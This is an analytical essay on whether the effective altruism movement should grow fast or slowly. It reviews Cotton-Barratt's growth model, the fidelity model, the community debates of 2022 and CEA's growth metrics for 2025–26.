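# The value of movement growth: should effective altruism expand fast or slowly?

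## The question and the model behind it

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and the community of people who pursue it. Scholars at Oxford University first formalised the idea, and according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. Some donate to charities that they expect to help unusually many people per dollar. Others choose careers in global health, farm-animal welfare, pandemic prevention or the safety of artificial intelligence. There are fewer committed members. In *Contra Stone On EA*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cited an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities of about 7,400 active members in 2020, growing by 14% a year, and guessed that the number had since reached about 10,000.

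The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences, moderates its online discussion site, the EA Forum, and supports hundreds of local groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes community growth as the cornerstone of CEA's current strategy. This is a return to expansion after the years that followed the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022. Members of the movement have disagreed about expansion for over a decade. At a San Francisco conference, Rob Wiblin (2015) set out the strongest case he could make against growth, including the effort of bringing newcomers up to speed.

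The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* tag is for posts on "how large the movement should grow, how quickly, and why". Posts about recruitment methods alone belong under a related tag, *Building effective altruism*. When the Forum's editors discussed what to call the narrower growth tag, one pointed out that growth, meaning more people, is only part of movement building, which also includes better coordination and training people already involved.

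### Size, speed and breadth

People often treat three questions about growth as one: how large the movement should finally be, how fast it should get there, and how wide a range of people it should include. Answering one doesn't necessarily settle the others. A community of 10,000 that grew by 14% a year would pass a million in about 35 years, so someone can want a huge movement without wanting to rush its growth.

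The tag page describes one risk of growing quickly and another of becoming large. If many people with particular interests join quickly, they could gradually shift the whole movement towards those interests, a risk that more deliberate growth might avoid. Coordination may also become harder in a large movement, even if it grew slowly.

Breadth is about who joins. For *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it respected about speed and breadth in the same interview. One contributor who favoured a narrow movement wanted to target people at about the 90th percentile of altruism and the 99th percentile of performance in their field. The answers in favour of a narrow movement also included a wish for growth "a bit faster" than the pace of the time. A supporter of breadth wanted every philanthropist to know what effective altruism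 is, which could happen without many of them joining.

### Awareness and inclination

Much of the later debate rests on a model that separates knowing about a movement from favouring it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), a working paper from the Global Priorities Project, then part of CEA, places every person on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is awareness, meaning how much the person knows about the movement. The vertical axis is inclination, meaning how favourably the person feels towards it, or would feel on learning more. Even someone who has never heard of EA therefore has an inclination, and a movement has more room to grow if its future audience is favourably inclined.

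Early on, nearly everybody is at the left because they know little about the movement. People move right as they learn, and may shift up or down a little on the way. Those who reach the top right corner, well informed and favourable, make up the movement, while those at the bottom right are its informed opponents. Supporters spread the idea to newcomers, and opponents give newcomers reasons to dislike it. Cotton-Barratt added that a small, keen group without opposition may shift public policy more easily than a larger group with vocal enemies.

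He described four situations in which a movement could settle:

- Saturation: the movement grows large enough to do all the useful work on its issue, and further growth brings nothing or does harm. His example is fundraising for a specific project.
- Collapse: people turn against the movement, or merely lose their enthusiasm and stop recruiting, and it shrinks. His example is Marxism.
- Controversy: almost everyone knows about the movement, a fraction actively supports it, and many others do not. He expected most large movements to end here, and gave abortion as an example.
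- Acceptance: almost everyone knows about the cause and agrees with it, as with the removal of lead from consumer products.

Cotton-Barratt thought EA would most likely end in controversy, and that collapse was improbable but very important to avoid. He ruled out saturation because EA was unlikely to run out of useful things to do. In the comments under his announcement of the paper, a reader of the draft objected that growth could still flatten in the same way if the movement ran out of people it could efficiently reach.

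Two kinds of outreach correspond to the two axes. Publicity raises awareness among many people, for instance through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination, as a persuasive opinion article might. Which is better depends on whether the movement's final size is fixed. If it is, as under saturation and acceptance, outreach can only help the movement reach that size sooner, and publicity usually does so faster. (Cotton-Barratt noted that publicity also creates opponents faster, and if they slow growth enough, advocacy could be the faster route.) If the final size depends on how people feel about the movement, as under controversy, advocacy may matter more.

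### What a recruit is worth when the final size is fixed

A graph of membership against time rises and then levels off at the final size. Cotton-Barratt assumed that extra recruits today shift the whole curve to the left, by as long as the movement would otherwise have taken to gain that many people. The area between the old curve and the new one is the extra work, counted in years of membership:

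benefit = (final size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day. The benefit is 90,000 person-days, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work (work on the problems themselves, or donations to it). This value comes from speeding up the whole movement's growth, so it depends little on how long the particular recruit stays.

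The result depends heavily on the movement's final size. Each recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. Slower current growth also makes a recruit more valuable in this calculation, unless it is a sign that the final size will be small. If the same movement were gaining 5 people a day, ten recruits would bring growth forward by two days and each would count for 50 years.

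Matt Wage had earlier put the value of recruiting much higher in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*. He argued that a strategic person could probably find and persuade one equally effective altruist within two years, so those two years would do as much good as the rest of the recruiter's career. Brian Tomasik replied in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* with an example of a movement that grows 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and so on until it levels off at 50. Starting one period sooner raises the total over 23 periods from 884 to 933, a gain of only 5.5%, though an early member who sees the movement nearly double each period might expect the total to double. The difference of 49 equals the final size minus the starting size, which matches Cotton-Barratt's formula. Early recruitment can be worth many years of work, but still far less than unending exponential growth would imply.

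### When goodwill is at stake

The calculation changes if outreach can alter the movement's final size. Take again a movement of 10,000 that gains 10 people a day, but is now on course for one million. Suppose a controversial stunt would bring in 300 people and permanently put off 1% of the potential audience. If the final size also falls by 1%, the movement ends up 10,000 people smaller, even though 1% of its present size is only 100 people, fewer than the stunt brings in.

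The 300 recruits bring growth forward by a month, which the formula values at 990,000 people multiplied by 30 days, or about 81,000 person-years. But once the movement reaches its plateau, the lost 1% amounts to 10,000 people, or 10,000 person-years every year. Cotton-Barratt compared the two effects twenty years after that point, by which time the stunt has destroyed more than twice as much work as it created. He gave no break-even date, but dividing 81,000 by 10,000 puts it about eight years after the movement reaches its plateau. Losses during the climb would make it somewhat earlier.

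Small changes in a movement's appeal can greatly change its size because the people likely to join are at the far end of a distribution. Cotton-Barratt supposed that inclination to take part follows a bell curve across about a billion people. If only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average take part, the movement levels off at 72,000 people. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000, almost half as many again. A movement could lower the threshold by describing itself better or by dropping its unpopular ideas. He thought dropping ideas was powerful but risky, since the ideas that put people off might be the valuable ones.

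He therefore advised EA members to avoid hostility and needless controversy, moralise sparingly, and win over good communicators early, so that newcomers first hear of the movement from somebody they respect. He also counted direct work as a form of outreach, because it shows commitment and gives supporters something to point to. In global poverty, where proven programmes already existed, he thought that for most people a little more effort would do more good in movement growth than in direct work. In less established fields, such as reducing existential risk, he leaned towards direct work.

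### The dollar estimates

Cotton-Barratt then tried rough figures for EA. He assumed a movement of 3,000 people who each did $5,000 worth of direct work a year, growing by 10 people a day. At that rate, one recruit would bring growth forward by a tenth of a day. He cut this to a fortieth of a day because people take many steps on the way into a movement, and a new member advances only some of those steps. Finally, he gave a wide range for the movement's final size, which excluded the possibility of collapse.

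| Final outcome | Members | Direct work per member per year | Total per year | Value of a recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 50,000 | $5,000 | $250 million | $17,000 |
| Median | 1 million | $3,000 | $3 billion | $205,000 |
| 90th percentile | 50 million | $1,000 | $50 billion | $3.4 million |
| Mean | – | – | about $10 billion | $700,000 |

Only the $700,000 in the last column is his figure. The other values come from applying his method to each outcome separately. Rare, very large outcomes pull up the average, so a recruit is worth more than three times as much at the mean as at the median. He reduced the $700,000 to $300,000 because later work may be worth less and some recruits would have done useful things anyway. The same reduction would leave about $90,000 at the median and $7,000 at the 10th percentile.

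For inclination, he assumed that raising the opinion of all 10,000 people who already knew the movement well by one standard deviation would raise public opinion at the plateau by a tenth of a standard deviation for twenty years. A noticeable improvement in one person's opinion, which he set at a fifth of a standard deviation, would then add about 25 members in expectation. It would add around 200 if the movement reached its 90th-percentile size and, on the same bell curve, about seven at the median size. He valued the improvement at $600,000 after discounting later work, then divided by four to get $150,000, because opinions fade over time and as they spread to new people.

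So by his estimates, improving the opinion of one person who already knew of the movement was worth half as much as gaining a new recruit, which is the numerical basis for his emphasis on goodwill. That basis is weak. He wrote that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", though he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. The reader who had commented on the draft would not have been surprised, and doubted both that EA could become very large and that inclination mattered more than awareness.

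The growth rate, at least, can be partly checked. Rethink Priorities estimated that the movement had 7,400 members in 2020. If it had 3,000 in 2015, it grew by about two and a half people a day, a quarter of the rate Cotton-Barratt assumed. Even 10,000, the top of Rethink Priorities' 90% range, implies fewer than four a day. The two counts may define membership differently, but the gap is wide. Under his formula, slower growth would raise the value of each recruit if the movement's final size stayed the same. It is also a reason to lower the estimated chance that 50 million people will ever join.

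Even so, the paper had influence. Cotton-Barratt wrote *How valuable is movement growth?* in one to two weeks, by his own account in the discussion beneath it, and offered it mainly as a set of tools for thinking. In 2022, Max Dalton, who ran CEA at the time, wrote in the same discussion that this line of thinking had influenced many community-building efforts, "mostly for better".

### The assumptions that carry the result

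The formula for a recruit's value holds only if growth comes mainly from members. When people arrive because of a political event, a new technology or a related movement, an extra member today does little to speed up later arrivals. Even where members do the recruiting, it may get harder over time. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Ryan Carey recalled that his closest friends had been far easier to recruit than anyone he approached later. He estimated that EA grew by over 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year in 2018–2020. The S-shaped curve allows for such a slowdown, but a recruit who has run out of receptive friends will not speed up growth as the formula predicts.

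The conclusion that the stunt is a net loss depends on a different assumption, that lost goodwill never returns. At 10 people a day, the movement in the example grows by 36.5% a year. Even if it kept growing at that rate, it would take about 15 years to reach a million people. For the stunt to be a net loss, people would have to hold it against the movement for roughly two decades. The public remembers some scandals that long, but may not remember a tactless newspaper headline. Cotton-Barratt assumed in his dollar estimate that opinions fade, and assuming the same here would weaken the case for caution. If the stunt led to collapse, though, fading memories could not easily undo it.

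He also assumed that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it is done. If work now is worth more than work later, direct work becomes more valuable relative to recruitment, and among forms of outreach, publicity becomes more valuable relative to advocacy. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft by Nuño Sempere (2020), makes timing the central question and models a movement as an investor who can spend now, save for later or use resources to recruit. Tomasik observed that a head start matters much more if the decisive moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI, comes while the movement is still growing steeply. Tomasik also doubted that there would be a plateau. Most past social movements have faded, some because they won, so faster growth may only bring an earlier peak, followed by decline.

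The model's two axes, awareness (how much people know) and inclination (how much they like what they know), also leave out whether people have understood the ideas correctly. CEA's later "fidelity model" focused on that problem.

### The 2017 foreword

Two and a half years later, Cotton-Barratt wrote in a foreword to the paper that its largest omission was the extra effort larger movements spend on communication and coordination among their members. Because of this effort and diminishing returns to work within any one area, doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value. The 2015 calculation had assumed that work grows in proportion to membership, except in the larger dollar scenarios, where each member contributes less.

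He gave no formula for this, but a simple one shows roughly how much it matters. Suppose that a movement's value rises with the square root of its size, so that doubling the membership adds about 41%. In the example with a final size of 100,000, a recruit is then worth about 6 years of a present member's work instead of 25. With a final size of 10 million, the figure falls from 2,500 years to about 84. The correction most reduces the value of the very large outcomes, which had supplied most of the value in the dollar estimates.

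The foreword also considered who joins, which the paper had left out. People differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so Cotton-Barratt suggested that the ideal community might contain as many as possible of those very well placed to help, and few others, so that the core group can coordinate easily. This community could be small for some problems and large for others. He wrote that global poverty had made the omission easy to miss because that cause benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

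## The case for fast growth and the case for slow growth

Supporters of rapid growth think that EA is much too small and that its caution about expanding is mostly habit. In one of their thought experiments, EA sought mass appeal from the beginning, with newspaper columns, online advertisements and a club at every major university, and now has a hundred times as many people. It did this badly, and 99% of members misunderstand at least one core principle. Many joined hoping to find a well-paid technology job, and nearly all think that the best anyone can do is earn money and give it away. Someone who took over a major EA organisation in that world might run more introductory courses or write better material for beginners, but would never propose expelling the 99%. Supporters argue that if nobody would shrink the larger movement, a preference for the present size looks like status quo bias.

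The story assumes numbers that favour its conclusion. One per cent of a movement a hundred times larger is as many people as EA has now, so the story keeps a well-informed group the size of today's movement and adds 99 people for each member. If each of the 99 did only 1% as much good as a well-informed member, they would roughly double the total good done. But this assumes that they don't hinder the well-informed members, which opponents of rapid growth dispute. Reluctance to expel people is also weak evidence that recruiting them was wise, because expulsion makes enemies.

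The same argument for speed makes the stronger claim that the worst case is very unlikely and no worse than the status quo. On Cotton-Barratt's model, the worst case is worse than the status quo. The controversial stunt in his example left the movement smaller in the long run, and a collapse would be worse. Rapid growth is also hard to reverse, whereas a movement that waits can speed up later, though it loses the work that additional members would have done in the meantime.

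### Ordinary jobs and a tenth of income

*Making Effective Altruism Enormous*, a 2022 essay, estimates that at most 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people strongly embraced EA, and concludes that the movement was at least a thousand times too small. Much of the argument is about money. EA donors had tens of billions of dollars not yet committed, but the charity evaluator GiveWell was $200 million short that year and had raised its bar to programmes eight times as good as giving cash to poor people. Funding every programme better than cash, and then the cash as well, would take at least tens of billions of dollars a year. The author didn't think finding more billionaires could sustain this.

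Most members of the enormous movement would therefore keep ordinary jobs and donate perhaps 10% of their income. If ten million people each earned $50,000 and gave a tenth of it, they would donate $50 billion a year. A movement of that size might also persuade politicians to spend foreign aid better.

A larger movement would also need more causes, because returns fall as money and people enter a field, and because talents differ. A petroleum engineer would probably do more good in geothermal energy than as a novice in AI safety research. The author would also welcome people who prefer to give close to home. Americans donate about half a trillion dollars a year, and the author thought that moving a couple of billion of it from useless projects to effective work on rich countries' problems might do more good than most people in EA do.

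"Big-tent" effective altruism requires less of its members. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Amy Berg describes Anne, who cares about reproductive rights because of her own experiences and supports the charities that best secure them for very poor women. Anne clearly fits this version of the movement. But she did not choose her cause by asking where she could do the most good overall, and a narrower movement that required this might exclude her.

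### The fidelity model

Opponents of rapid growth worry about what happens to ideas as they spread. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan set out the fidelity model, which CEA used to choose its methods of outreach. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail survives when somebody passes it on. Children who whisper a message along a line usually end up with nonsense, while people who forward an email pass on an exact copy. With EA the audience generally hears the message, but many channels have no room for the qualifications. Vaughan compared channels on four components:

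- Breadth: how many ideas a speaker can cover.
- Depth: how much nuance the speaker can add to them.
- Environment: whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds.
- Feedback: whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate.

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four. A long private conversation and a conference lasting several days both do well on all of them.

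Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full argument also depends on who would otherwise have filled the job, what else the person is good at and which skills the work would teach. The philosopher William MacAskill spent 15 pages on it in a journal, and a master's thesis covered it in 100. Newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." CEA concluded that it should rely less on the mass media and more on books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic work.

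The headlines are evidence that the press simplifies, but they don't measure how much harm this did. They reached far more people than the journal article, and some of those readers presumably went on to learn more. Vaughan had no figures for how many did, or for how many people the headlines put off. The idea that distortion harms the movement comes from Cotton-Barratt's model, in which lost goodwill can reduce the movement's final size.

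Some ideas are also easier than others to simplify without distorting them. Vaughan later agreed that people could safely be less careful with effective giving, the advice to donate where the money does most good. It is close to what people already believe, and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular trouble. When Vaughan asked for counterexamples, someone offered one, a misunderstanding that had probably affected one person's donations. It had arisen in a personal conversation, which was supposedly the safest way to spread ideas.

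Others accept the fidelity model but reject CEA's reluctance to use social media. People discuss EA online anyway, so if its organisations stay silent, strangers learn about it from critics or from supporters who have misunderstood it. An official account could at least offer a better summary and link to a fuller explanation. This argument is stronger when a movement is already well known. By 2022 newspapers were covering political campaigns linked to EA and MacAskill was about to publish a book, so silence would no longer have kept the movement obscure.

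### Dilution and crowding

Simplification could eventually change what members themselves believe. Vaughan's example was the phrase "high-impact cause", which in 2017 meant a problem that was large, relatively neglected and potentially solvable, with strong arguments or evidence behind it. It might come to mean any problem with some evidence and a few plausible remedies, and then accepting EA's ideas would hardly change what a person did. Vaughan was unsure whether this dilution was a serious worry.

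An organiser of a university group in Colombia described something like this in the comments on *Making Effective Altruism Enormous*. Many members most wanted to help within Colombia. Everybody accepted the criteria for comparing causes, but when discussing particular causes, they found unmeasured benefits in the ones they already liked. The organiser struggled to see what difference EA's ideas had made to their plans and was thinking of making the group more selective. Another reader replied that a Colombian group might be best placed to solve Colombian problems. That may be true, but by the organiser's account, most members had not chosen their causes for that reason. This is only one group, and the organiser suspected that their own dislike of contradicting people was part of the problem.

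Newcomers also take up other people's time, even if they understand the ideas perfectly. At EA conferences, experienced members give career advice to almost anyone who asks. If 2,000 randomly chosen people came to the next conference, the advisers would have to stop giving advice or begin screening strangers. In a foreword he later added to his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt wrote that its largest omission was burdens of this kind.

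### The student groups of 2022

Worry about growth increased when student groups received a surge of money and energy. In *Bad omens in current community building*, Theo Hawking (2022) argued that the groups were putting off some of the people EA most needed. Their organisers aimed to produce "highly engaged EAs", who are easier to count than people who are only influenced. Hawking imagined two students at an introductory session. Alice disputes an assumption, and the organisers thank her but carry on as if it were true. Bob has been looking for a purpose and is soon eager to help. Hawking's concern was that organisers who must show results will spend their time on Bob, and that EA will lose independent thinkers as this happens across many groups.

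Fast growth makes this worse because successful recruiters produce more recruiters. Suppose an organiser using a particular method recruits ten highly engaged members a year, and two of them become organisers who use it too. Even if every organiser stopped after one year, the number of organisers would double annually. The method would soon supply most of EA's new members, whether or not it attracted people who reasoned well.

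Hawking's evidence was personal experience and the stories of a few friends, one of whom had raised objections in an introductory course and never received a satisfying answer. In the comments, an organiser in Cambridge recalled overhearing about ten groups of three students call EA a cult after passing a stall at a freshers' fair, which was 1% to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. This evidence doesn't show that the fastest-growing groups reason worst, and Hawking was not yet confident enough to claim that they do. Such a pattern would be hard to detect because people who walk out seldom explain why. Another commenter, who had talked to organisers at several leading American universities, found that they distinguished enthusiasm from ability and cared more about whether members did good research or started promising projects.

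In *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important*, Luke Freeman (2022) of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, argued that EA should welcome a wide range of views and present itself as a question about how to do the most good. He said he was not arguing for a rapid increase in highly engaged members. One new pledger, who had begun helping to run a local group, left a conference feeling "discouraged and embarrassed" about neither earning enough nor doing direct work. A movement gains nothing by losing people like that, even if it wants to grow slowly.

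A commenter took "big tent" to mean "big movement" and objected that organisers should spend their limited time on top universities and on people ready to change careers. The commenter later acknowledged the misreading. Max Dalton, then head of CEA, also complained in the discussion that Freeman had conflated the movement's speed, size and openness.

Dalton himself was concerned about the quality of reasoning. He thought that new members would usually have had less practice in careful thinking, and that groups tend to reason less well as they get older and bigger. *Smuggled assumptions in "declining epistemic quality"* challenges arguments of this kind for assuming that it is easy to tell who reasons well, that good reasoners usually agree with one another, and that a small group of better thinkers will achieve more than a larger group of worse ones. Dalton's claim needs only the last of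 these assumptions, and he gave no measurements to support it.

### How slow is slow?

Dalton suggested growth of around 30% a year. A commenter on *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* independently chose the same rate as one at which EA could keep its nuance, and pointed out that 50 years of such growth would make the movement about 500,000 times as large. The table compares this rate with slower and faster ones. The last column shows how many members would have been involved for less than a year, if nobody left.

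| Annual growth | Growth over 50 years | Time to grow a thousandfold | Members in their first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117-fold | 72 years | 9% |
| 14% | 700-fold | 53 years | 12% |
| 30% | about 500,000-fold | 26 years | 23% |
| 100% | – | 10 years | 50% |

A movement of 10,000 people that grew 500,000-fold would have 5 billion members, so growth would have to slow long before that point. The commenter accepted this and cared most about the size at which the movement levelled off, which would depend on the impression EA left on people who did not join.

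The table supports patience if EA grows by 30% a year, a rate it was not known to have reached. That is about twice Rethink Priorities' estimate of 14% and three times Carey's estimate for 2018–2020. At either of those estimated rates, even a thousandfold increase would take more than half a century. Freeman told Dalton that 30% was fast by most standards and that nobody fully controlled the rate, since books, donors and political candidates all attracted attention. Dalton agreed, but said that above 35% he would begin to favour cutting some outreach or making it harder to get into conferences.

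### What respected insiders wanted

The people 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously in 2020 disagreed just as much. One wanted to aim for "100% of everybody" and thought it was a mistake that EA Global, the main conference, had become smaller than it was four years earlier. Another ruled out a mass movement like environmentalism but worried that growth was near the low end of the good range. A third was glad that EA had switched from expanding as quickly as possible to expanding carefully, but wondered whether the switch had gone slightly too far.

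Others cared more about how newcomers would be treated. One wanted the community to be delighted by a schoolteacher who gave 10% of their income to an effective charity, so that the teacher didn't feel worthless beside people in a handful of favoured organisations. Another feared that growth would make the shortage of EA jobs more painful. One proposal was to call people "aspiring EAs" if they agreed with the ideas but gave only 1%, so that they could take part without diluting the active community. 80,000 Hours picked the interviewees, so their answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

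### Max Daniel's alternative

Max Daniel, who helped decide which community-building projects the EA Infrastructure Fund supported, thought 90% of the discussion should be about how to grow and 10% about how much. He wanted EA to have a structure that could absorb very large numbers of people and direct them to suitable groups, careers and discussions. He answered the worry that 2,000 strangers would ruin a conference by saying that they would ruin a mathematics lecture too. Enormous numbers of people can still learn mathematics because they don't all have to be in the same room.

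Few mathematicians ever make a breakthrough, but Daniel saw little sign that mathematicians worried about the rest diluting their discipline. Many students start mathematics, most find that it isn't for them, and the best gradually move towards the best departments. Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, taught himself from G. S. Carr's collection of 5,000 theorems. Few people would otherwise remember Carr, and Daniel doubted that he would have compiled it if mathematicians had cared only about their top contributors.

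Jan Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, had proposed something similar, a "hierarchical networked structure" organised by place, function or field of research. He was responding to the grantmaker Nick Beckstead, who had described EA's lack of work for large numbers of people, comparable to the work Teach for America had found in schools. Without such work, many people would have nothing to do even if they were sorted well.

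Daniel acknowledged that mathematics might be a special case. Mathematicians largely agree on which questions matter and can check the answers, which makes talent easier to recognise. EA lacks both advantages in many of its fields. Daniel's idea fits donations better, because people can give to a recommended charity without anyone first judging their ability. Dalton thought that a community of donors who relied on expert recommendations could grow by more than 200% a year, and hoped that Giving What We Can would become one. If EA was growing too fast, he wanted Giving What We Can to send fewer people to it for a while, which would let the two grow at different speeds.

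A reader of *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* wanted to go further and have a mass movement for effective giving and a separate, smaller one for careers. Its author disliked dividing people by method when they shared goals.

### Where the sides part

The thought experiment about the 99% assumes that teaching can restore lost nuance. Each well-informed member would have 99 people to teach. If each ran a course for ten people a year, the teaching would take about ten years, even if nobody else joined. At 30% growth, by contrast, there are more than three established members for every newcomer. The chance of recovering nuance therefore depends partly on the speed of growth. It may also depend on who has lost it, since an introductory course can correct members' misunderstandings but doesn't reach people who only read about the movement in newspapers.

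People also disagree about whether a talented few produce most of the impact. Many who favour a narrow movement think they do, and one commenter noted that even donations come disproportionately from a few large givers. Such concentration supports narrow recruitment only if organisers can recognise those few in advance. Daniel's example of Ramanujan suggests recruiting widely, and a commenter on *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important* added that if EA is wrong about its priorities, it may be turning away people whose skills it does not yet value. Hawking feared that zealous recruitment would repel the most talented people, while *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* predicts that a more accepting movement would attract them, though neither gives figures.

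It is also unclear how long a bad reputation lasts. Freeman thought that first impressions would be hard to shake, and the case against Cotton-Barratt's stunt depends on the same assumption. But Hawking's bad impression of EA faded. At university, other students warned that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and Hawking stayed away from the local group. Later, friendships with older members who never tried to convert anyone changed Hawking's mind. However, people who never get over a bad impression are unlikely to write essays on how EA should recruit, so cases like Hawking's are easier to find than cases where the bad impression lasted.

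## Growth after 2022 and the dispute over resuming it

When Hawking and Dalton wrote about student groups in 2022, many people in EA thought money was practically no longer scarce. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was one of the movement's largest donors, and CEA later attributed a burst of growth to his money and fame. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

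CEA had also expanded quickly. Its spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff increased only from 24 to 34. But an anonymous commenter who followed CEA's published data noted that conference attendance fell in both 2023 and 2024 and use of the EA Forum had declined steadily since FTX collapsed. In 2024, under a new chief executive, Zach Robinson, CEA stopped pursuing growth. It hired more than 20 people but cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly by spending less on events.

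FTX was a much harsher test of EA's reputation than the publicity stunt in Cotton-Barratt's example, but the movement did not collapse. CEA described the declines in many of its programmes as modest. CEA's provisional data suggested that EA in early 2025 was smaller than at its peak but still larger than in 2021, before the boom.

### A return to growth, with limits

In March 2025, in CEA's 2025–26 strategy, *Stewardship*, Robinson announced the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX collapsed. He argued that growth would lead more people to do good through their careers and donations, and would show donors, members and outsiders that EA had recovered. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out the second benefit because it values recruits only for the work they bring forward.

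CEA did not want to grow as fast as possible or repeat a boom and bust. It committed to watching for bad actors, harmful changes in culture and newcomers who had bad experiences, and to improving EA's reputation and finding more donors at the same time. Jessica McCurdy, who led the work on growth, asked student organisers to keep advertising widely at the start of term and then concentrating on the few people who took the ideas most seriously.

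### What grew in 2025

CEA measures growth with an engagement funnel, which sorts users of its programmes into tiers. It aimed to grow each tier by 7.5–10% in 2025. The table gives the counts that Li and colleagues published, with percentages recomputed from those counts.

| Tier | What typically qualifies someone | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Opening three pages of the main website, or a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
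| Actively involved | Attending a local EAGx conference, or finishing an introductory course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after using CEA's programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |

Every tier grew at least twice as fast as the target. Growth was still slower than the 30% a year Dalton had suggested in 2022, although he meant growth of the movement and CEA counted its own users.

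Some of the published percentages for individual programmes don't match the counts beside them:

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | Published increase | Recomputed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGx and similar conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |
| Introductory fellowships at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| Highly engaged members at pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |
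| Highly engaged members at other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 135% | 38% |

In the last three rows, CEA seems to have given the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count. All four programmes still grew, and the errors should not affect the tier totals.

The lowest tier is the hardest to interpret. Its largest component is the 40,208 people who opened at least three pages of the main website, about 9,200 more than in 2024. CEA redesigned the website during the year and moved its Opportunities Board there, which became one of the most viewed pages. Either change could have led the same number of interested people to open more pages. CEA also can't identify most of these visitors, so it had to guess how many it had already counted elsewhere. Other growth came from new or larger programmes, including a big online conference and nine one-off events called EA Summits, up from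 three.

EA Global provides better evidence. Attendance rose 28%, from 2,294 to 2,943, and CEA says that it did not lower the bar for admission. CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more emails encouraging people to apply. Average satisfaction rose at all three conferences, and the cost per attendee fell. Apparently, many people who already met the standard had not been coming. However, anyone in a higher tier also counts in the tiers below, so each additional attendee appears in three rows of the first table. The similar growth rates are therefore not independent evidence.

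Use of the EA Forum hardly changed. The number of people logging in rose by 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. CEA regarded this as a success, because use had been falling for two years and CEA had cut the staff time spent on the Forum from about five full-time positions to two.

The top tier comes closest to measuring impact. CEA uses public LinkedIn data to count people who hold a high-impact job and used its programmes in the previous three calendar years. It lost access to the data in November 2025 and extrapolated the figures for the rest of the year. About 30% of the growth came from people who already had such jobs and used a CEA programme for the first time. CEA does not claim to have caused the other career changes. Its best guess is that this tier also grew by about 20% in 2024, when CEA was not trying to grow.

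CEA explains that people take time to find jobs, so the top tier reflects earlier work. But fewer people were using its programmes in 2023 and 2024. Perhaps those who joined during the boom were still finding jobs, or perhaps job changes depend little on how many people CEA reaches. The 2026 count should help distinguish these explanations, because its three-year window will no longer include 2022.

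CEA's spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding an Oxford office and a grantmaking arm that it took over in 2025. Costs fell by 7% in the second tier and rose by 3% in the third, but rose by 24% in the lowest tier, or 59% including marketing and communications. CEA therefore reached more committed people at little extra cost, while its spending on newcomers grew at least as fast as their number. Its staff grew from 42 to 66 during the year, and people hired partway through 2025 will cost more in 2026.

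It is also unclear how much of the growth was recovery, because Li and colleagues gave tier counts only for 2024 and 2025. A programme that lost 10% of its users in each of two years and then gained 25% would be only about 1% larger than at the start. Earlier, in October 2023, CEA had estimated that projects serving newcomers had grown by 30% since 2022, and those serving people further along by 68%. The anonymous commenter argued that later data suggested these figures were far too high. Angelina Li replied that the estimates had been very uncertain and had covered more than EA's general community-building projects.

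CEA chose a lower growth goal of 10–15% for 2026, a rate at which a tier would double in five to seven years. It described 2026 as a year for improving its programmes before a much larger increase from 2027. Sarah Cheng, who ran CEA's Online Team until mid-2026, reports in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the team met its main growth goal for the year before the end of June, partly by adding full-time jobs to the Opportunities Board. That shows rising use of one service, but it doesn't show whether EA as a whole is growing at the planned rate.

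### Whether a funnel leaves the question open

Robinson took the 2025 results as evidence against talk of the "death" of EA, but Harri Besceli thought EA was dying despite them. Besceli had managed CEA's grants to local community builders from 2018 to 2021 and worked at its EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026. Two months after leaving, Besceli argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that a movement can gain users while it declines as a community and as an honest attempt to find out how to do good.

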